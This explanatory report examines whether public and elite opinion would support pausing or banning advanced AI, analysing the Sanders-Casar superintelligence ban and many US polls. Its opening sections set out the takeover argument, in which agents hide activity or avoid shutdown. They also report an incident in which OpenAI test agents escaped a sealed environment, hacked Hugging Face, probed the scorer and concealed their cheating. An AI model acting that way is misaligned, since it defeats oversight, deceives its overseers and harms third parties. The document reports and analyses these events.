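# Would public and elite opinion support stopping AI development?

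## What a stop would mean and what support for it requires

Some researchers, campaigners and politicians want governments to slow, pause or ban the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear people could lose control of it. Many others doubt the danger or seldom think about it. Whether governments act will depend partly on the opinions of the public and of elites, the people whose position gives them unusual influence on policy, such as politicians, officials, AI researchers, company leaders and prominent commentators. The question entered ordinary party politics in the United States in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban AI that surpasses human ability.

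The fear behind these proposals is of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against people's will and possibly cause human extinction. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train it, adjusting billions of numerical settings until its output scores well, and nobody can reliably tell from the settings what the system will pursue in a situation that training did not cover. Companies increasingly run such systems as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. If an agent far more capable than any person pursued a goal its makers never intended, the argument goes, switching it off would block that goal, so a good enough plan would include avoiding shutdown, perhaps by hiding its activity or copying itself elsewhere. The agent would not need malice or consciousness to do this. The encyclopedia article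 *Superintelligence ban* traces the worry to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that an AI able to improve itself could rapidly exceed human oversight. Sceptics doubt, for example, that systems will become so capable or that engineers would fail to notice and correct a bad goal in time.

### Slowing, pausing, banning, and not building

In a slowdown, development continues, but more slowly than companies would choose. An engineer who wants longer safety tests before each release supports a slowdown, but she might still oppose a pause because Chinese laboratories would keep working. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports a version of this objection. Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

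A conditional pause halts work on systems beyond a stated level until someone meets a stated condition, such as proof of safety. A ban on superintelligence permanently prohibits building AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks, but leaves present systems in use. A doctor who hopes that superhuman AI will one day cure cancer might support the pause and oppose the ban, because the ban would forbid such an AI even after someone had proved it safe.

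Pauses and bans count as a stop, but slowdowns do not. Strictly, neither does a moratorium on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, because it halts only construction and companies could keep training new models in the data centres they already have. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work but fears superintelligence could support a ban and still oppose the moratorium, because it would make the chatbot scarcer and more expensive.

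The opposite combination is probably more common. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres at the November 2026 midterm elections, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. He attributes most of those votes to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure rather than opposition to AI research, so a town's vote against a data centre doesn't show what its residents think about superintelligence.

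### From an open letter to a bill in Congress

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) quotes the letter's main demands, which were that the pause be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories kept training. The letter's complaint was partly about democracy, and a longer extract in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) includes the line that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

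The second call came in October 2025, in a statement whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. It demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This prohibition is a conditional pause, since the statement names the terms on which work could resume. Public support is one of the two conditions for lifting the restriction, which is unusual because most campaigns need public support to impose one.

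Sanders cited both documents in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which he introduced on 25 March 2026. The bill would halt new data centres until Congress legislates against the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). A forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, notes that it also covers upgrades to existing centres and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. The danger of losing control of AI was only one of the grounds for the bill, and PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* also lists the environment, utilities and jobs.

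The Hugging Face incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing its agents in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Over a thousand agents got out, and some hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says they hunted for answers to their assignment, tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, is more precise. It reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, after exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test's scorer operated, and less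 to steal the answer key.

Politicians' accounts of the incident are more lurid. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes agents' messages such as "We should obey collective" and says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. But OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and the discovery of its agents' likely role to 20 July. The agents were after a test score, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew, so the incident was not a takeover. It did, however, put two steps of the takeover argument, an unintended goal and the concealment of its pursuit, into a news story about a real company and a real victim. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, disclosed three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access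 to other organisations' systems, and that Meta disclosed one.

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk. Neither bill would impose a stop, but on 3 September Sanders and Casar announced one that would ban superintelligence. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on his own industry to slow down. Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version a day later. By then, possible candidates for the 2028 presidential election were rushing out their own AI proposals,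 according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The Act's scope depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's official summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Three weeks later the sponsors' release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, required that the system exceed human performance "across most domains". The first wording would have covered a machine that is only as good as a competent person at a wide range of office work, but the second does not. Under both versions, a system also counts, whatever its general intelligence, if it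 is capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The bill described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* combines a permanent ban with a conditional pause. The pause would cover systems whose training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model), and companies could not deploy systems they had not yet released, until the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. The bill sets no date for the pause to end. A milder 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, aimed at testing advanced systems and gathering data for later oversight, sets its threshold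 ten times higher, above 10²⁶.

"No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said at the launch. That fairly describes the pause, under which people would keep roughly the chatbots they have, without improvements. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* expects slower releases of more powerful tools. The ban fits Casar's statement less well, because it also covers what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists among these the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Agents that tried to hide their cheating in July arguably already have the capacity to deceive humans. How many current systems the Act would allow therefore depends on how strictly the new department interpreted that clause.

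Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break certain provisions of the Act could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare these terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Standard reports that others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter, and a company that broke the law could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The Act also directs the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

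The Act combines a pause, a ban and a regulator, which Landes rightly treats as separate requests. A voter might want only the regulator, and so might an organisation that takes the danger seriously. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, for example, praised the sponsors for confronting superintelligence but asked for "a more measured approach". A poll that finds support for the Act as a whole cannot show which part people liked.

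### The argument that opinion would carry a stop

Stated in full, the argument has seven premises.

1. Enough people believe that advanced AI is dangerous in the relevant way, meaning that it could escape human control.
2. They prefer a stop to milder rules such as audits, kill switches or mandatory testing.
3. Their support survives its price: delayed medicines, slower growth, a possible advantage for rival countries, and years of waiting.
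4. The warning is respectable enough for a politician or official to act on without looking foolish.
5. Elites agree, or follow the public where they do not.
6. Other countries that could build such systems join in.
7. Institutions turn the opinion into law and keep the law in force.

Seven independent premises with an 80% chance each would all hold only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). These premises aren't independent, though, since a second Hugging Face incident, with deaths, would probably make the first five all more likely. A stop could also happen without some of them.

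The first is the most obvious candidate. People can support a stop because they fear for their jobs, resent their electricity bills or distrust technology billionaires, and a legislator's vote counts the same whatever the reason for it. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, have found common cause against data centres. Such a coalition also gets around the fourth premise, since its members can object to a power station without mentioning extinction. But the coalition might not hold out for a stop. Cheaper electricity would satisfy voters who joined because of their bills, but it would do nothing about superintelligence.

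A stop needs public enthusiasm or elite conviction, and each can partly make up for a lack of the other. If presidents and company leaders became frightened enough to agree on a pause themselves, the first three premises would reduce to a much weaker one, that the public does not revolt. A public that cared enough could also pressure reluctant politicians into supporting a stop.

The United States could begin a pause alone, as the Act proposes, so passing a law doesn't require the sixth premise, about other countries. But that premise is close to necessary for the law to achieve its purpose, because a superintelligence built in China would be no safer for Americans than one built in California. It also affects the third premise, since a pause that looks like surrender to a rival becomes harder to support with each month it lasts.

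That leaves the second, third and seventh premises. If the public is content with audits, legislators can easily satisfy it without stopping anything, and the FRONTIER Act already gives them a way to do so. Companies could in principle stop without any law. Sanders's office lists past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their systems outpaced their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed down unilaterally before and would again. Even if he is right, a company that stops voluntarily can restart whenever it chooses. A lasting stop therefore needs the seventh premise, and it also needs the second and third unless elites impose it on an indifferent public.

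### How to read a poll

Much of the evidence on these premises comes from surveys, which estimate the views of a whole population from a sample, usually of one or two thousand people. The estimate works best when people are selected at random, so that every adult has a known probability of selection. The margin of error then measures the chance variation that random selection causes. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a result near 50%, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. If pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure. The margin is larger for subgroups, reaching about 6 points for 250 Republicans in the same sample. For the change between two polls of 1,000 people each, it is a little over 4 points.

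Many AI polls use opt-in panels, in which people volunteer to answer online surveys, often for small payments. Pollsters weight the answers so that the panel matches the country on traits such as age, education and past vote. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured, such as volunteers being more at ease with technology than their neighbours, and it does not remove people who click at random to collect the payment. The margin of error reported for an opt-in poll therefore understates the real uncertainty. In any poll, the margin of error also excludes the effects of question wording and of non-attitudes, which are answers that people with no prior opinion make up on the spot.

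The sponsor matters for the same reason. An advocacy group can hire an honest pollster and still choose which questions to ask, what respondents read first, and which results to publish. Readers can guard against this by reading the exact question and, where possible, comparing it with one from an organisation with no stake in the answer.

The Associated Press report on the Act cites a poll by the AP-NORC Center and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. With samples of about a thousand people, a 12-point rise would be far too large to attribute to chance. But worrying about AI's environmental impact is quite different from wanting to forbid anyone to build the next model.

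## Whether ordinary people believe AI could take over

The first premise is that enough people believe AI could escape human control. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of American adults said that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. More saw a high risk of nearer harms: AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%), and rising economic inequality (54%). The Pulse of NH also ran ABC's report on the poll, under the title *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October on a randomly recruited panel, which avoids the main weakness of opt-in surveys. The margin of error is 2 points, or 2.8 for questions that only half the sample answered.

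The extinction question only approximately measures belief in a takeover. Someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI's help could answer "high risk" without thinking that any AI will disobey its makers. Someone else might expect AI systems to seize control but leave people alive, and so rate the risk of extinction as low.

### Possible, likely, worrying, important

Polls on this subject also mix up thinking a takeover is possible, giving it a probability, worrying about it, and ranking it above other problems. A nurse might think a takeover is possible, put the chance at 2%, feel uneasy when she reads about it, and vote based on hospital funding. In an early poll in April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) separated some of these by asking 2,444 American adults how worried they were, how likely extinction was within 10 and 50 years, and which threats to humanity's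 existence they thought most likely.

Most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total, 63%, matches the figure in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* Interviewing began the day after Amodei called on his industry to slow down, so his call may have raised these percentages a little.

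Many people nevertheless doubt premises of the takeover argument. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61% of the 1,770 adults in an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is also right, at least a tenth of respondents thought both that AI would destroy humanity and that it would never surpass human intelligence. These beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine less intelligent than people could still start a nuclear war, but some of these respondents probably had no settled opinion. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 adults from the same month. About 42% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI, the kind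 that produces text and images, "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. Anyone who really believes that generative AI is limited in this way has no reason to fear a takeover. The share who agree may have fallen since the Hugging Face incident, which came nine months after the survey.

Fewer people think the catastrophe is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The shares who answered "high risk" to Ipsos (33%) and "significant" or "almost certain" to Public First (37%) are similar. The 27% figure is perhaps the best guide to how many people think extinction likely, because "risk" mixes the chance of an event with its severity. A parent may call letting a toddler play near a pond a high risk without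 expecting the child to drown. But the gap between 27% and 33% could also have other causes, since Jain's poll covered only voters and came before the summer's incidents.

Worry is much more common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival. But people can easily say they are concerned without being very worried. When Quinnipiac asked about AI in general in March, 80% were concerned but only 38% were very concerned. The question closest to a takeover is in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Even more worried that people would use the models to harm others, and Quinnipiac's results ranked the two worries the same way. A voter who mainly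 fears scammers and terrorists might be satisfied with rules on who may use AI and for what.

Very few people rank AI above other problems. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list, so about 2% both thought it likely and listed AI.

The claim in Jain's headline that the 25% "don't care" goes too far. Someone with rent to pay and a sick mother quickly fills two slots, and people may also leave out a problem they feel powerless over. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. Theusch brings up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to exterminate people, but his first concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He says he can do nothing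 to control where AI ends up.

Other surveys rank AI differently because they list different issues. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), made for the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in March 2026. The firm used a "maxdiff" experiment, in which people repeatedly choose the most and least important items from short lists, so an issue can score even if it is nobody's top concern. The firm also found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue it tracked. Two fears about AI, neither of them about a takeover, ranked high in Chapman University's spring 2026 survey of American fears. AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

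### Why eight in ten want human control

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This is compatible with the much lower 33% in the Ipsos poll because AP-NORC asked what the government should aim for, while Ipsos asked how large a danger is. Similarly, people who think a house fire is very unlikely still want a smoke alarm, and would probably call it very important.

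The AP-NORC question also involved no trade-offs, since respondents could call several aims important at once. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. But only about half gave the same importance to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, so the eight in ten don't just approve of whatever an interviewer reads out.

"Human control" can also mean something much more ordinary than preventing a takeover. In March Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81% still wanted both the AI and a human to read theirs, 14% wanted only the human, and 3% only the AI. In the same poll 80% would refuse a job in which an AI program supervised them directly. People who want a doctor to check their scans, or a human boss,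 will say yes to human control whatever they think about superintelligence. So we can infer from the eight in ten that hardly anyone would mind a politician promising to keep humans in charge, but not how many people think humans might lose control.

### What has changed since 2023

Most polls on this subject can't be compared over time because their wording differs, but one question goes back to 2023. That year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. Both groups had lived through the same improvements in chatbots and the same worsening news, so the evidence alone probably didn't cause the rise among liberals.

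General attitudes toward AI have changed less steadily. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, but that series started too late to show the earlier decline Gallup found.

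Shorter series deserve even less weight. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 respondents, in which 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society. That was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but only 3 points above August's 36%. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could explain the difference.

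The belief that AI could be catastrophic is also at least three years old. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The wording differs too much from Public First's to measure any change between the two polls. But most Americans evidently accepted the possibility long before an AI agent had attacked anyone, and few voters have since come to list AI among their top issues.

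### Who believes it

Poll results on age appear to conflict. Ipsos and Eom and colleagues found younger people more negative about AI, and AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But Fox News found older voters more insistent on regulation, and CBS News reports that views in its September poll don't closely follow age.

| Answer | Younger adults | Older adults | Source |
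|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 65% (under 30) | 53% (40 and over) | The Pulse of NH |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | 57% (18–25) | 44% (65 and over) | Eom and colleagues |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 78% (born 1997–2008) | 82% (born 1946–1964) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Regulating AI is urgent | 69% (under 30) | 84% (65 and over) | Fox News |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 81% (born 1997–2008) | 67% (born 1965–1980) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
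| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 75% (18–29) | 84% (45–59) | Gallup |

Much of the conflict between the polls comes from differences in their questions. Whether people call regulation urgent depends partly on their view of government, so a 22-year-old can think AI is bad for society but not call regulation urgent because they expect little from regulators. The polls do disagree about jobs, where nearly the same question produced opposite age patterns. The pollsters used different methods (Quinnipiac's interviewers phoned people and offered "not much of a difference" as an answer), but the published results don't show which poll is right.

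None of the questions in the table is about a takeover or extinction. The clearest age finding is Gallup's, that the share of adults under 30 who see more harm than good in AI rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. They may well have become more afraid of losing control of AI, but trouble finding a first job could also explain the rise.

Women are more worried about AI than men, with 44% of women and 32% of men very concerned in Quinnipiac's March poll. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 48% to 49% of people at every education level called AI very or extremely risky for society. In an Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans said the risk of extinction from AI was high.

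Concern seems to rise with knowledge of AI and fall with use of it. In a Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, against 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, while Chapman found that heavy users worried less. Perhaps people who read about AI learn its dangers while people who use it mostly see it do routine tasks like formatting spreadsheets, or perhaps people who dislike AI avoid using it.

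CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Some people may therefore be applying a general opinion of AI to every harm a pollster mentions, including extinction. If so, the 33% partly measures dislike of AI as well as belief, and it could shrink if AI became more popular for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Before and after an evening at Harvard

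*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested whether argument can change people's beliefs about the danger from AI. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a public book event at Harvard. He argued for about 13 minutes that AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that systems trained on human writing may be better placed to interpret human goals. The last 13 minutes were for the audience.

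Attendees answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. Attendees chose from seven options, ranging from under 5% to above 95%. The question's wording is closer to describing a takeover than that of the national polls. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

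The median answer rose from 40–60% before the talk to 60–80% afterwards. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, if each answer counts as the midpoint of its range. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. If those who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

People new to the subject moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine went up and none went down, with an average rise of 12 points, compared with 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts went up, and two went down. These numbers are too small to show that expertise makes people resistant to Soares's arguments, or much about newcomers in general.

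This audience was also very unusual. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in a 2023 survey, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median answer of 5%. Before Soares spoke, 93% of his audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are probably more open to its argument than people who don't.

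The study's design has other limits. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. No comparison group heard a different talk, such as one by a sceptic. Forty people answered only the first survey, so the results overstate the effect if unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. The study is decent evidence that interested newcomers can become more worried in an hour, but it provides very little evidence about uninterested people, who make up most voters.

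### What "contested" means here

Americans aren't evenly split between people who believe AI will destroy humanity and people who deny it. In Public First's poll, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and a looser definition of belief, such as Jain's "likely", raises the share to about a quarter. Deniers are harder to count because pollsters seldom offer "impossible" as an answer. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival, so at most 27% weren't, including people with no opinion.

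In Public First's poll, 46% called the risk that AI will destroy humanity "moderate" or "significant". The 37% who chose neither of these nor "almost certain" must include some who see a small risk and some who don't know. So roughly half of Americans, and perhaps more, think AI might destroy humanity but aren't convinced that it will. Those who answered "significant" or "almost certain" together fall well short of a majority, so a majority for a stop would need many people who consider the risk moderate at most.

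## How support changes between slowing, pausing and banning

About two-thirds of Americans say they support a pause on advanced AI, or even a ban on superintelligence, when a pollster asks about that policy alone. Far fewer choose a ban when the question also offers mandatory safety standards. The argument's second premise is that people prefer a stop to milder rules, so questions that offer a milder alternative test it best, but pollsters have asked fewer of them.

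### One policy at a time

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64% of adults said so in the AP-NORC poll, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, 63%, for February, before the summer's incidents. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. AP-NORC's three answers add up to almost 100%, so hardly anyone there was unsure, and more people than in Pew's poll said the pace was "about right" or too slow. If the two polls are comparable, people without an opinion mostly choose "about right" or too slow when they have to choose, and the share saying "too fast" barely moved in eight months.

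People can say AI development is "too fast" without wanting the government to do anything. In September 2026, Reuters/Ipsos came closer to a policy question by asking whether a slowdown would be good or bad. Among respondents, 55% said good, 13% said bad, and about a third gave neither answer.

Support for slowing down is even higher when the question contrasts it with recklessness. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% wanted speed despite mistakes. Few people will choose an option that sounds like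 favouring mistakes, and someone who thinks AI companies are already careful could choose the careful option in both polls while opposing any slowdown.

Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI development in July 2023, while 8% wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, sponsored the poll.

Pauses are almost as popular as slowdowns. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that, in the summer of 2025, 67% of respondents favoured pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, but only 36% were strongly in favour. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until someone proves advanced AI safe. On a different question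 in that survey, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once people had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe.

The most drastic of these proposals had at least as much support as the others. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about the Sanders-Casar plan to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the plan and 25% opposed it, with 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans in favour.

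The table runs roughly from the mildest position to the most drastic. It includes two questions from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, *The AI Safety Majority*.

| What people were asked about | Alternatives in the question | Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | About right, too slow | AP-NORC | US adults, reported October 2026 | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
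| AI is advancing too quickly | Right pace, too slowly, not sure | Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly |
| A careful approach | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | About 80% to 20% |
| A slowdown | None; good or bad | Reuters/Ipsos | US adults, September 2026 | 55% good, 13% bad |
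| Slow, heavily regulated development | None; support or oppose | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | Nearly three-quarters support |
| A pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | None; support or oppose | Verasight | 1,509 adults, summer 2025 | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven | None; support or oppose | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | Just under two-thirds support |
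| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| The same temporary ban | Mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute | The same 1,007 | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | None; support or oppose | Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | 68% support, 25% oppose |
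| Never developing superhuman AI | Developing it only once it is safe, through normal business, or as fast as possible, among others | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | 30% never |
| Stopping AI completely | Slowing down, among others | CBS News | 2,051 adults, September 2026 | "Very few" |

In the questions that name a single policy, support for pauses and bans stays within a few points of two-thirds. The low results all come from questions that include a milder policy among the answers. If people reacted mainly to how drastic a policy is, we would expect support to fall steadily down the table instead.

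Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an even stranger case of the same pattern. In August 2026, 59% of Americans said AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Strict regulation would let companies keep building, yet it did worse than the Sanders-Casar plan. Hardly anyone would want a ban on superintelligence but object to strict rules. More likely, strict regulation did worse because the Rutgers question offered innovation as a reason to reject it.

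The order of the table is debatable, because a stop can be drastic in how long it lasts or in how much it forbids. The AI Policy Institute's ban is short, but it would forbid next year's ordinary chatbots if they were more powerful than this year's. A ban on superintelligence is permanent but would still allow ordinary chatbots, so a teacher who uses AI to mark homework might find it much easier to accept.

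"Stopping AI completely" sounds broader than either. Respondents to the CBS News poll may have thought it meant losing the chatbots on their phones, and someone could reject that but still support the Sanders-Casar plan. CBS also found that most people think the United States needs to develop AI to stay competitive, and those people would naturally prefer slowing down to stopping.

### What the wording and the sponsor add

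Verasight began its question by saying that "some experts have proposed" the pause, and mentioned no experts who disagree. That gives respondents an authority to agree with. The proposed pause would also end once stronger regulations were in place, whether or not anyone had proved AI safe. Someone who only wants the regulations could reasonably say yes to get Congress to pass them sooner.

The Future of Life Institute gave its respondents much more to read. Before asking about policies, it described superhuman AI, mentioning both proponents and critics, and had people rate possible benefits, such as ending disease, and risks, such as human extinction. Most Americans don't spend several minutes weighing extinction before forming a view of AI. The exercise may have made a pause look more reasonable, but it may also have made the answers more informed.

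In that survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so over a third must have supported both. Those answers can be consistent, because a government could pause now and allow slow development later. Among the 15% who knew least about what AI can already do, an immediate pause was the second most popular policy, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group. At least some of them were probably agreeing with whatever they read.

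A question that offers several positions can separate supporters of a permanent ban from supporters of a conditional pause. When the institute asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 30% said never. Since 64% said either never or only once it was safe, about 34% took the second position. The large majority that appears to support a stop is therefore split almost evenly between the two groups. Both oppose development for now, but they would disagree about whether to proceed if someone announced proof of safety.

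Majority support for a pause does not seem to depend on the sponsor having a stake in the answer. Verasight, which sells surveys and has no obvious interest in AI policy, found slightly more support than the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The question wordings differ, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that one-sided questions are a bigger concern than dishonest pollsters.

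In spring 2023 YouGov asked in several ways about the six-month pause proposed in that letter and found 58% to 61% in favour. When Rethink Priorities asked again with a more neutral wording, support fell to 51%, with 25% against. The one-sided wording had inflated support, but even with the more neutral wording, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one.

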